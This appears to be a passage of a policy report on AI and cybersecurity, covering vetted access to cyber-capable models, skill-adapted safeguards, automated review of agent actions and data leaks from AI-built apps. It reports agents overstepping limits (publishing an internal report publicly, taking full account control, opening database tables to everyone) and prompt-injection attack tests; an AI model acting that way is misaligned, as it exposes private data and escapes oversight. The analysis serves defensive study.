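volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × attackers, without AI).

If the 10,000 novices became 15,000 and each made four attempts a year instead of two, the volume uplift would be 3. At a 5% success rate, they would carry out 3,000 successful attacks a year instead of 200. Onboarding uplift could have this effect even if AI helped little with the later steps, because people who would have given up at the start would continue and some would succeed.

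The paper estimates how much AI changes the number of attacks of several kinds, grouping attackers by capability from OC1 (least capable) to OC5 (most capable). The largest estimated increases are in fraudulent messages sent by OC1 attackers and data theft by OC2 attackers. The paper estimates that current AI would reduce the number of spying attacks by OC5 attackers. These figures come from a risk model, not counts of real attacks, but they are consistent with RAND's advice that AI companies should concentrate on not enabling new attackers.

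## Whether safeguards should depend on the user's skill

An AI company can hinder inexperienced attackers by training its models to refuse to write attack programs. But defenders sometimes need these programs, for example to check that a patch has fixed a vulnerability in their own server. The company could verify who its users are and relax the restrictions for those it trusts. It could instead estimate each user's skill and adjust warnings and limits to match, or give everyone the same strong protections and try to make them convenient enough for experts to tolerate.

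### Trusted access at OpenAI

Since February 2026, OpenAI has checked the identity of security professionals under a programme that *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents as a pilot alongside stronger safeguards for all users. In April the company began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks should guide who gets access, because OpenAI did not think it appropriate to decide centrally who may defend themselves.

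OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how approval changes a model's answers. A user names a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and asks for a program that exploits it. If the user has standard access, GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. If the user has trusted access, it writes the attack program and a vulnerable practice server to try it on. When the user then asks it to run the attack against a live website, GPT-5.5 still refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, writes a program to do so. Somebody with no training could have typed both requests, and the answers depend on the account's permissions rather than the user's knowledge.

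The refusals come from both a filter outside the model, which screens requests, and the model itself, which has learned to decline some of them. In August, OpenAI introduced two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue relaxes the filter for defensive work, such as studying malicious software or checking repairs. Red adds models trained to accept riskier requests.

The difference between the levels is large for advanced work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models carried out requests such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0%. Blue hardly helps here because the model still refuses after the filter is removed. OpenAI wrote this test to cover high-risk requests, so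 it shows little about how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

By the end of November 2026, access depended on both the level and the model.

| Level | Who can apply | Models with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations only | The same models, GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
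| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Selected Red organizations | GPT-6 Cyber as well |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, at first only to a small number of approved customers. The company feared that the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands, Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set for a task, a protection that applies regardless of who the researcher is.

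An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, live where the programme operates and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small login device that a thief cannot copy over the internet. Organizations may have to describe their security capabilities and planned work. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, purpose, risk and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion requires OpenAI to judge how useful someone is, which is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria the company wanted in April.

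Even verified experts start with the standard safeguards after approval. In an organization, an administrator has to enable looser safeguards for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's Codex app, each approved user must also turn on a switch.

### Anthropic's and Google's programmes

Anthropic began more cautiously. In April 2026, it gave only about 40 organizations access to its model Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers.

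| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, studying malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Breaking into systems with the owner's permission, writing attack tools | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 |

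Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier.

Google offers its security models to a narrower group. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes the Fairwind Program as limited access for governments and trusted partners. Some partners can use a special Gemini model in CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google gave these partners its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, in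 October, before other customers. In November, Google opened another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to paying developers and businesses, according to *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026).

### Identity and purpose are not skill

Identity checks discourage deliberate misuse because a person who has given the company a passport and a photograph risks losing the account, and perhaps a police investigation, if they attack someone. This deterrent works equally well for skilled and unskilled people, but the checks don't show whether someone can tell a real vulnerability from a false alarm.

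Checking a user's purpose can favour the people most able to do harm, because a skilled attacker with a registered business may look much like a professional tester. Anthropic has to detect later that such a person has broken the rules, so it normally requires members of its programme to let it keep records of their use.

Of Anthropic's access tiers, Red Team Access comes closest to checking skill. A company's own testing team can submit certificates such as OSCP, a qualification in breaking into computer systems. But it can submit a conference talk or an old test report instead, and not every member needs a certificate. The evidence mainly shows that the team does this work. Skill matters even less in the lowest tier, Defense Access. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval for this tier covers everyone, including people who have never done security work.

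Verified users can still cause accidents, for example by pointing an agent at the wrong server. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to keep agents away from sensitive systems and strongly encourages them to let an automated review approve risky actions instead of giving the agent full access. So the company does not treat verification as a substitute for the protections ordinary users have.

The salon owner does not need any of these programmes, because Anthropic's ordinary models will review her code and repair known problems without any verification. Checking her passport would not have protected booking 1042 either.

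### Adjusting protections to the user

A tool that adapted to the user's skill might warn the salon owner in plain words, before she published her site, that strangers could read her customer list. It might also keep the site offline until it passed a check and make her wait a minute before she could dismiss the warning. A security engineer might instead see a one-line technical notice beside the publish button.

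Some of the experiments described earlier tested parts of this design, but none matched the version to the user's skill. In Virk and Liu's study of business users, professional experience did not explain who benefited from the more detailed explanations, so a tool that chose the format by job title might often choose the wrong one.

Yan's experiment gives a rough idea of the trade-off between errors and effort. An automated review spared laypeople almost half the questions. Protection was slightly weaker, though this difference may not be real.

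The evidence for forced pauses is more indirect. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers who caught a bad assertion had spent longer on it than those who accepted one. The extra time may have helped them notice the fault, or they may have taken longer because they already suspected one. If the second explanation is right, a compulsory wait would delay everyone without making anyone suspicious.

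To test whether adapting to the user's skill helps, researchers would have to randomly assign novices and experts to the detailed or the short version, then record the flaws they missed and how long they took. Giving experts the short version is worthwhile only if they do about as well with it, or save enough time to justify the additional mistakes.

### The case for adapting

The argument for adapting safeguards to the user's skill is that skill changes the risk, that a tool can measure skill, and that people with different skills need different protection. Each of these claims is partly true.

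Skill changes the risk, but security knowledge seems to matter more than years of programming. Even security knowledge is an uncertain guide, because people who have it may be overconfident. Jost and colleagues suggested this as a reason why people with a security background got worse results with paid Gemini. An expert who is confident in their judgement is also likely to be the first to ask a tool to drop its warnings.

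A user's skill lowers the risk of accidents but raises the risk of deliberate misuse. A tool that relaxed all its safeguards for experts would spare them needless warnings, but it would also help the most capable attackers. A tool that adjusts its safeguards to skill would therefore have to treat warnings about accidents separately from refusals to help with attacks.

Supporters of adaptation can accept all this and adapt only the protections against accidents, based on security knowledge alone, but they still have to measure that knowledge. The simplest way is to ask users, but an impatient novice can claim to be an expert. A short quiz is harder for a novice to pass, although they can get the answers from another chatbot. Certificates are more reliable, and Anthropic prefers those it can confirm in a public register, but few ordinary developers have one.

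A tool could also infer skill from the conversation. Hitzig and colleagues used an AI model to rate users' command of the task from their conversations. A tool that relied on such a rating would drop its security warnings for the accountant with the reconciliation script, who may know nothing about security.

Technical detail in the request may be an even worse basis for setting safeguards. In the replay experiment by Deng, Fan and Meng, flaws returned more often with detailed professional prompts than with simple ones. A tool that treated such prompts as proof of expertise would relax its protections when the agent was more likely to leave something out. Judging expertise by the number of sessions is no safer, since experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often than newcomers did.

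Measuring users' skill also creates a record of what they do not know. An employer might want to see which developers a coding tool classes as novices, even though those developers had only asked the tool for help. The toolmaker could delete each estimate at the end of the session, but the tool would then have less evidence the next time and would misjudge users' skill more often.

The strongest reason to treat users differently is that safeguards can needlessly obstruct experts. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, by August 2026, leading models were frequently refusing requests from many defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and refusals slowed some participants in RAND's trial. The chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day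 to finish work that earlier models had not completed after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish this praise from a customer, and the gain came partly from a better model as well as from fewer refusals. Still, a defender who cannot get help during an attack may suffer damage, and one who is refused too often may switch to a tool with no useful safeguards.

These drawbacks come mostly from refusals to do the work, which verified access already addresses. They are a weaker argument for dropping warnings or checks that run in the background. Toolmakers could match the wording of these safeguards to the user's skill and keep them equally strong for everyone. An expert mistaken for a novice would lose a few seconds reading a plain-language explanation of a risk, but dropping a check for a novice mistaken for an expert could let strangers read her customers' phone numbers. Users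 could also choose the wording themselves, because a wrong choice would do little harm.

### Experts whom nobody recognizes

Any scheme that gives more access to recognized experts puts those it does not recognize at a disadvantage. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access helps companies that can afford expensive contracts, while independent maintainers of free software have to deal with what automated tools find in their code. Large companies also depend on that software, so weak protection for a maintainer can leave a bank vulnerable.

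OpenAI and Anthropic have partly answered this objection. Both let individuals apply for their lower level of access, and Anthropic lists maintainers of free software among the intended applicants. OpenAI also gives selected maintainers access to Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. But neither company lets individuals apply for the level that covers the most advanced work, so a maintainer who knows a program better than anyone else may still be unable to get the help that a large company gets to test it.

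Small testing firms can apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access. Those without a recognized accreditation or similar proof need at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work, so a skilled tester who opened such a firm last month would have to wait.

Identity checks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the user. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of its own technical error, then asked them to reapply without promising to readmit them. Support staff cannot overrule or explain a failed check. Someone who loses every login device must wait 48 hours to recover the account, and the attack they are trying to stop may be over by then. Shared access within an organization would reduce the harm from such failures, but it would not help people who work alone.

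### What it costs to misjudge someone

A hypothetical example shows how accurate a measure of skill would have to be. Suppose a security check causes each user 1 unit of lost time and annoyance, but prevents an expected loss of 0.4 units for an expert and 6 units for a novice. Dropping the check would leave each expert 0.6 units better off and each novice 5 units worse off.

If a tool exempts everyone it classes as an expert, and a share p of them really are experts, dropping the check pays only if

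0.6 × p > 5 × (1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 5 ÷ 5.6, or about 89%. One mistaken novice cancels out the savings from more than eight experts.

Whether a tool reaches 89% depends on its accuracy and its users. For example, a tool might recognize 80% of experts and mistake 10% of novices for experts.

| Experts among 1,000 users | Experts exempted | Novices exempted by mistake | Experts' share of those exempted | Result compared with checking everyone |
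|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77.4% | Loss of 206 units |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 88.9% | Loss of 10 units |
| 700 | 560 | 30 | 94.9% | Gain of 186 units |

The same measure would therefore do harm in a website builder for small businesses but good in a tool for professional programmers. It could become harmful there too if more beginners started using the tool and nobody adjusted the threshold.

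False claims of expertise also reduce the gain. In the last row, the gain would become a loss if another 38 novices pretended to be experts. Impatient users have a reason to pretend, because the exemption immediately saves them a unit of effort and their customers may bear most of the loss.

Even a perfect measure of expertise would bring only a modest gain. With 300 experts among the 1,000 users, checking everyone produces a net benefit of 3,320 units, and exempting only the experts would add 180. Halving the burden of the check would save 500 units without classifying anyone. It would also raise the required share of experts among exempted users to about 98%, because an expert would then save only 0.1 units by skipping the check. A toolmaker with a limited budget would probably gain more by making the check quicker than by working out who needs it.

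The example also treats every project as equally important. Suppose the check prevents 0.4 units of loss when an expert builds a small site like the salon's. On a payment system where a breach does four times as much damage, it would prevent 1.6 units, so the expert should keep it. A novice building a page with no customer data could perhaps do without it. A tool can detect whether a program stores phone numbers or card payments more easily than whether its user understands access control. Protections that vary with the data at stake are therefore more likely to be worthwhile than protections that vary with the user's skill.

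### The same protections for everyone

If safeguards are the same for everyone, there is no need to estimate users' skill, so nobody has to prove their expertise or admit they lack it. How well these safeguards work depends on how often they get in users' way and what users do when that happens.

Secure defaults interrupt people least, and few developers in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment overrode the one Java gave them. A toolmaker can also load security instructions into an agent for every user, which worked well in the replay experiment. Defaults still cause false alarms when they are wrong for the job. For example, a database that hides all data unless a rule allows access will also hide the salon's price list, though customers will soon complain that it is missing.

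In Anthropic's permission-prompt test, automated review of an agent's actions stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic reports that the review also stopped two actions by agents its own staff were using. In one case, an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, a user asked for permission to read billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. The company's employees presumably know the tool better than most users, but they still needed the review.

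The review can also protect experts from instructions they may never see because an attacker has hidden them in a web page or file. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 such attacks ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, automated review in Codex reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models with Anthropic's review. But even without the review, they succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models, so most of that resistance comes from the models themselves.

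Stricter review usually means more false alarms. After the safety organization Apollo Research shared attacks that had got through, Anthropic gave the reviewing model more information about the projects it was protecting. On new attacks, the better-informed reviewer caught about half of those the original reviewer missed, and missed about 2% of those the original caught. The test used only attacks, so it does not show whether the change also blocked more harmless actions.

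In Anthropic's earlier tests, the review blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. That sounds negligible, but an agent may take a hundred actions in an afternoon. If each has a 0.4% chance of a needless block and the blocks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

At Gusto, a company that makes payroll software, about 10% of sessions contained a block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the review is useful without slowing people down, but the figure does not distinguish justified blocks from mistaken ones. Many blocks barely disrupt the user because the agent finds another way to continue. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that the review blocks far more permitted actions when the request is vague, which makes blocks more troublesome in those cases.

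### How people switch protections off

Claude Code users can switch out of automated review with a keyboard shortcut. By June 2026, before the review became the default, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about commands. They may have less reason to do so now that there are fewer prompts. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who used the review proposed about 25% more code changes than others, but they had chosen to use it and may have been more productive anyway.

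An off switch does not ensure that only experts turn off a check, because novices can also have a selfish reason to do so. If a novice bears only a tenth of the 6 units of loss in the example above, her share is 0.6 units, which is less than the 1 unit she loses by keeping the check on. The toolmaker could remove the switch, but experts with unusual, legitimate work would then have to use another tool.

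Anthropic has a stricter rule for a few actions. The review is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. Users who insist must leave the automated mode or run the command themselves. This is harder for less skilled users, even though nobody measures their skill, because an expert can type the command in seconds while the salon owner would first have to find out what to type. She could ask a chatbot for the command and paste it in, but the extra step gives her another chance to ask why the agent refused.

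Employers can also decide whether a safeguard applies to their staff. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made automated review the default for all 550 employees. An administrator can instead turn it off for a whole organization, which would remove the protection from novices as well as from the experts who found it annoying.

### Blocking publication

A toolmaker could also refuse to publish any site that fails a security check. The number of false alarms would depend heavily on which problems the check covered. In Andročec's experiment, scanners reported 13 to 14 problems per application even when the agent had received security requirements, so a rule that blocked every site with a finding would stop most sites, and users would soon look for a way around it.

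A narrower check would have a better chance. Suppose it stops 80% of sites with a serious flaw and 10% of safe ones. If 910 of 1,000 sites have such a flaw, which is close to the share with any vulnerability in the audit of published applications, the check stops 728 flawed sites and nine safe ones. If agents improve until only 100 sites are flawed, it stops 80 flawed sites and 90 safe ones. A block that is clearly worthwhile today could therefore become a nuisance as the code improves, and the toolmaker would have to make the check more precise or replace the block with a warning.

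In the salon example, the agent could log in as one invented customer, try to open another's booking, and fix any fault it found before the owner saw a warning. It would first need to know which information is private. Before publishing, it could ask the owner a question such as "Who should be able to see a customer's phone number?", which she could answer in plain language. An expert could answer in a few seconds, and many experts might need the reminder, since the engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* also left such rules out of their first prompts.

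## Whether markets and liability punish careless use

A toolmaker that asks such a question, or blocks unsafe sites, makes its product slower to use and may lose customers to a rival that publishes immediately. Optimists expect the market to reward the safer tool anyway, and to correct careless use without new laws. They argue that people stop using services that leak their data, so builders learn to check their software or choose better tools, and toolmakers improve security to keep those builders.

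### What the argument needs

The market does work this way for the salon's calendar. Double-booked customers complain the same day, so the owner, who may lose them, knows what to fix.

Customers are unlikely to punish a salon whose booking site leaves their phone numbers unprotected. They cannot tell before they book whether the site will protect their numbers. If scam calls start a year later, they cannot tell which of the many businesses that hold their number leaked it, so they keep going to the salon. Even an owner who hears of the leak may not know what to ask the AI agent to fix, or whether the fix worked.

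George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. In his example, sellers of used cars know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers lower their offers. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore apply this to software in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). Buyers who cannot recognize secure software won't pay extra for it, so companies have little reason to make it.

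With an AI-built site, the seller may not know the quality either. An honest used-car dealer with a good car can offer a guarantee that would ruin a dealer with bad ones, so buyers can treat the guarantee as evidence of quality. But if the salon owner promises that her AI-built site is safe, customers learn only that she believes it.

Anderson and Moore also argue that security suffers when the people who could prevent a loss do not bear it. For example, when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security. But American banks could hire experts when they faced liability, which is harder for a salon to do.

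### Why builders skip a worthwhile check

Suppose that a professional security check costs 2,000 euros and cuts the chance of a leak by 5 percentage points. The leak would cost everyone affected 200,000 euros in total (these numbers are invented). The check is worth 0.05 × 200,000 = 10,000 euros, five times its price. Whether the builder buys it depends on a different sum:

value to the builder = share of the loss she bears × cut in the chance that she expects × total loss

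| | Bears 10% of the loss | Bears all of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a cut of 5 points | 1,000 euros: skips the check | 10,000 euros: buys it |
| Expects a cut of half a point | 100 euros: skips the check | 1,000 euros: skips it |

An expert who bears a tenth of the loss skips the check because other people would get most of the benefit. A novice who underestimates how much the check helps skips it even under full liability. Weak incentives and missing knowledge are therefore separate problems, and a builder in the bottom left cell needs remedies for both. Someone who knows how much the check reduces the risk will buy it only if she bears more than a fifth of the loss, and someone who bears the whole loss will buy it only if she expects it to reduce the risk by more than one point.

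A cheaper check would help with both failures. If it cost 50 euros, builders in all four cells would buy it. This favours having the toolmaker run checks automatically, because it can spread the cost of one scanner over millions of projects.

### The Lovable database flaw

A flaw in sites made with Lovable became public in spring 2025, long enough ago to see who bore the consequences. These sites often store their data with Supabase, a database service. The visitor's browser sends requests straight to the database, along with a key that is public by design and only identifies the project. Rules in the database, called row-level security, must therefore limit which records each visitor can see. If the rules are missing, a visitor can edit the request and receive the whole table.

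In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding the vulnerability on a marketing site built with Lovable and obtaining the email addresses of about 500 people. He and a colleague then scanned the homepages of 1,645 sites from Lovable's showcase. They found that 170 sites (10.3%) had inadequate access rules and exposed data such as phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. They did not log in to any of the sites, so they could have missed further leaks.

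The builders bore some of the harm. Strangers could use the exposed keys at the builders' expense, and in May, Palmer added a record to the marketing site that falsely marked him as a paying customer. An owner who understood the flaw would have had a selfish reason to fix it, but in his first email to Lovable, Palmer suggested that many users did not fully understand the database rules.

According to Palmer, Lovable first denied the problem in public and acknowledged his email without answering it. In mid-April another engineer demonstrated the flaw publicly. Ten days later, Lovable released a security scan, but it checked only whether a site had any access rule, not whether the rule was right. Palmer published the flaw at the end of May as CVE-2025-48757. Lovable disputes it on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to NVD's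 *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

Palmer worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable, so he had a motive to publicize bad news about Lovable. This also supports the optimists' case, since rivals have good reason to reveal faults that customers cannot see. But the market punishes those faults only if customers and investors care once they know.

| Period | Security | Business |
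|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer 2025 | Palmer publishes the database flaw | Lovable raises $200 million at a valuation of $1.8 billion |
| Late 2025 | Lovable makes new projects private by default | Annual recurring revenue reaches $200 million, and Lovable raises $330 million at $6.6 billion |
| February to August 2026 | Lovable reopens access to some users' chats by mistake | Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion |

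The first valuation comes from Dataconomy (2025), the second from Fortune (2025) and the third from Sifted's *Lovable raises $400m backed by EU’s Scaleup Fund* (2026). Lovable might have grown even faster without the flaw, but any loss of confidence was too small to stop its growth. The one sign of trouble was a 40% fall in traffic by September 2025, which Dataconomy reports, citing Barclays research. The article links the fall to doubts about whether the vibe-coding boom would last, not to security, and Lovable was approaching eight million users at the time.

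The mistake in the table's last row was in Lovable's own platform. Lovable is a well-funded company with professional engineers, yet it made the same kind of access mistake as its customers. "Public" projects originally let strangers read both the code and the user's conversation with the AI. Lovable told The Stack and others that many users had not understood this, and by December 2025 it had made projects and chats private by default. In February 2026, while reorganizing its permissions, it accidentally reopened the chats of public projects. A researcher complained that the later repair covered only new projects. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), a Chinese commentary, adds that the researcher had reported the problem 48 days earlier through HackerOne, which had marked the report as a duplicate.

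wiwi argues that a platform which sells itself on needing no technical knowledge cannot then expect its users to understand permissions. That is a fair objection to Lovable's position on the database flaw, even though only the owner of a site knows which of its data are private.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and people watch, became briefly famous in January 2026. Its founder announced that he had written none of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a Supabase key in the page and no access rules protecting the database. Anyone could read and change the whole database, which held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and more than 4,000 private conversations. Some conversations contained keys to the agents' owners' OpenAI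 accounts.

The repair took several attempts and was finished just over three hours after Wiz's first message. After the first two attempts, outsiders could no longer read the sensitive tables but could still rewrite any public post, which Wiz proved by changing one. Wiz then found another exposed table with 29,631 email addresses. The founder responded quickly once he knew of the problem, but specialists had to tell him what was still exposed.

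Moltbook got this help free because it was in the news. Wiz sells security products, so the publicity repays its researchers' time, while curl's maintainers get no such return for theirs. A security company has much less to gain from examining a salon's software. Moltbook's users bore much of the risk, since a stranger could have taken over their agents or run up charges on their OpenAI accounts. Fortune (2026) covered the leak the day after the last repair, but the bad press did not ruin the founder, and Meta bought Moltbook in March.

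### RedAccess's survey of exposed applications

Most AI-built applications are far less prominent. TechNode (2026) reports that people had created more than 60 million projects with Lovable by August 2026, and that applications built with it received more than 900 million visits a month. The average is about 15 monthly visits per project. Many projects were never online and a few popular ones must account for much of the traffic, so the typical builder has almost no audience to lose.

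The Israeli security company RedAccess looked for such applications across Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the company found 380,000 publicly accessible items, of which about 5,000 (1.3%) contained sensitive company data. PPC Land's summary of WIRED's report gives different figures, with more than 5,000 applications having essentially no access control and close to 2,000 of those appearing to expose private data. The larger figures mostly count public pages, many of which their owners meant to be public.

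Some of the cases were serious, however. Axios itself viewed a health company's list of clinical trials, a Brazilian bank's internal finances and a British cabinet supplier's conversations with customers. RedAccess also found summaries of doctors' conversations with hospital patients, and conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. These patients could not have switched providers in protest, because they had no way of knowing the applications existed.

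After the researchers notified the companies, the people responsible took some of the exposed applications off the web within days. The platforms mostly rejected the blame. Replit's chief executive said users choose whether an application is public and can change this with one click. Base44 said the owners of two applications had made them public on purpose. Lovable and Base44 complained that RedAccess had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate.

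The choice Replit describes is meaningful only to users who know they are making it. RedAccess found that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed the setting. Its chief executive, Dor Zvi, said that his mother builds with Lovable and that he did not expect her to think about access roles.

### What a breach costs the company

The published accounts of these three cases don't give the builders' losses, so research on ordinary companies has to serve as a guide. *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (Sasha Romanosky, 2016) analysed about 12,000 incidents in the United States. A typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, which was about as much as it spent on computer security in a year and equal to 0.4% of its annual revenue. The estimate excludes customers' losses. A company facing costs this low may sensibly decide against spending much more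 on security.

Customers and investors react to some breaches. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms*, found that attacks which exposed customers' financial information reduced the company's market value by more than the direct costs. Sales growth also fell at large companies and retailers. The study covers publicly traded companies, whose breaches make the news, whereas a salon has no share price and its leak may never be reported.

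Small companies may still suffer more in proportion to their size. At 0.4% of revenue, a salon that takes in 150,000 euros a year would lose only 600 euros, but a lawyer and an investigator cost about as much for a small leak as for a medium-sized one. A single bad incident could close the business, which gives the owner a strong reason to care if she thinks it could happen to her.

Companies that know about a flaw do not always fix it. SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real* cites a Checkmarx survey in which 75% of firms admitted that they frequently or sometimes release code they know is vulnerable. Checkmarx sells tools for finding such code, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Some of those decisions may also be reasonable, since a minor flaw can wait for the next release. But the result fits the top left cell of the table above, where a builder understands the risk and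 leaves others to bear it.

### What the platforms improved

Several improvements give some grounds for optimism. Lovable now runs a quick scan for problems such as missing access rules whenever a user publishes a project, though the user has to start the more thorough scan. Large companies commonly ask their software suppliers for an independent security audit, such as a SOC 2 report, which reveals one aspect of quality that buyers can't otherwise see. A salon's customers don't have the bargaining power to get this kind of evidence.

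The most important change is at Supabase, which many AI tools use. Supabase (2026) announced in April that it would stop opening new tables to outside requests automatically. The change took effect for new projects on May 30, and the date for existing projects was October 30. A builder must now open each new table on purpose, and forgetting to causes an error instead of a leak.

This protection can fail once an owner sees the error and asks the agent to make it go away, because the agent may open the table to everyone. Agents in Deng, Fan and Meng's audit weakened other protections in the same way. Opening a table also does not set rules for which customer may read which row.

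The dates do not fully support crediting the public scandals for Supabase's changes. Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) appeared on January 26, five days before Wiz contacted Moltbook. It announced that a feature revealing a database's structure to outsiders would be off by default in new projects. Wiz used a request for this kind of information to find the last exposed table at Moltbook. Supabase was already tightening its defaults by then, perhaps because of earlier reports such as Palmer's, or because its own engineers wanted to.

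The improvements had not removed the problem by autumn 2026. Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that the security company UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in. More than half contained personal data, and UpGuard blamed the exposure on applications designed by AI coding agents.

In November, the Hamburg security company Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt published an analysis of Lovable projects, which Cornelißen (2026) summarizes in *Lovable-Apps*. Of 34,545 projects that used Supabase, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in, and in 7,403 the records included email addresses. The exposed data included more than 1,000 entries with passport numbers. Lovable called such exposure an industry-wide problem.

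Crissy Field, which sells security reviews, cautions that not all of the 7,403 are leaks. Some of the addresses were public contact details or test data, and the sample came from a web archive that does not represent all Lovable projects. The analysis also cannot be compared with Palmer's 10.3%, because the two counted different things. It covers projects from December 2025 to September 2026, so it does not show the effect of the new default for existing projects. Even that default will leave old leaks open, because existing tables keep their permissions.

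Market pressure has so far changed toolmakers' defaults more than it has made individual builders careful. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* found that 91% of audited applications were vulnerable, which is consistent with this, although many were only weeks old and their owners had had little time to learn from experience.

### What European law makes builders pay for

A court might punish a careless builder even if customers cannot. Three European laws could apply to AI-built software, and they treat hobbyists and small businesses differently.

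| Law | When it applies | Hobbyists and small builders | A leak from the salon's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Since May 2018 | Exempts purely personal or household use, not small businesses | Covered |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after December 9, 2026 | Exempts non-commercial suppliers, with no general exemption for small businesses | Not covered if the only harm is lost privacy |
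| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since September 11, 2026; most others from December 11, 2027 | Exempts non-commercial suppliers and simplifies paperwork for small ones | Not covered, because an ordinary website is outside the law |

The Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was negligent. The revised version expressly includes software, and a lack of necessary security can count as a defect. The directive compensates only for injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. One of the salon's customers might have a claim if a flaw let a stranger delete her stored photos, but she would not have one if the stranger only copied her phone number.

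It is also unclear who would count as the manufacturer. The owner published the site under her own name, but a court might treat it as part of her service rather than as a product. The toolmaker also supplies software, and an injured customer could argue that a tool that routinely leaves out access rules is itself defective. Courts have not yet decided such cases under the new rules. A successful claim would be worth much more against the toolmaker than against the salon, because the toolmaker has more money to pay damages.

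The Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. Manufacturers of software and connected devices must design them securely, ship them with safe default settings and repair vulnerabilities. The worst violations can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Small firms can use simpler documentation and cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline for a first warning. If the salon owner offered her customers a phone app, she would probably have to comply, although she has never heard of the law. A coding agent that people install on their computers is probably covered as well, but a tool offered only through a website may not be.

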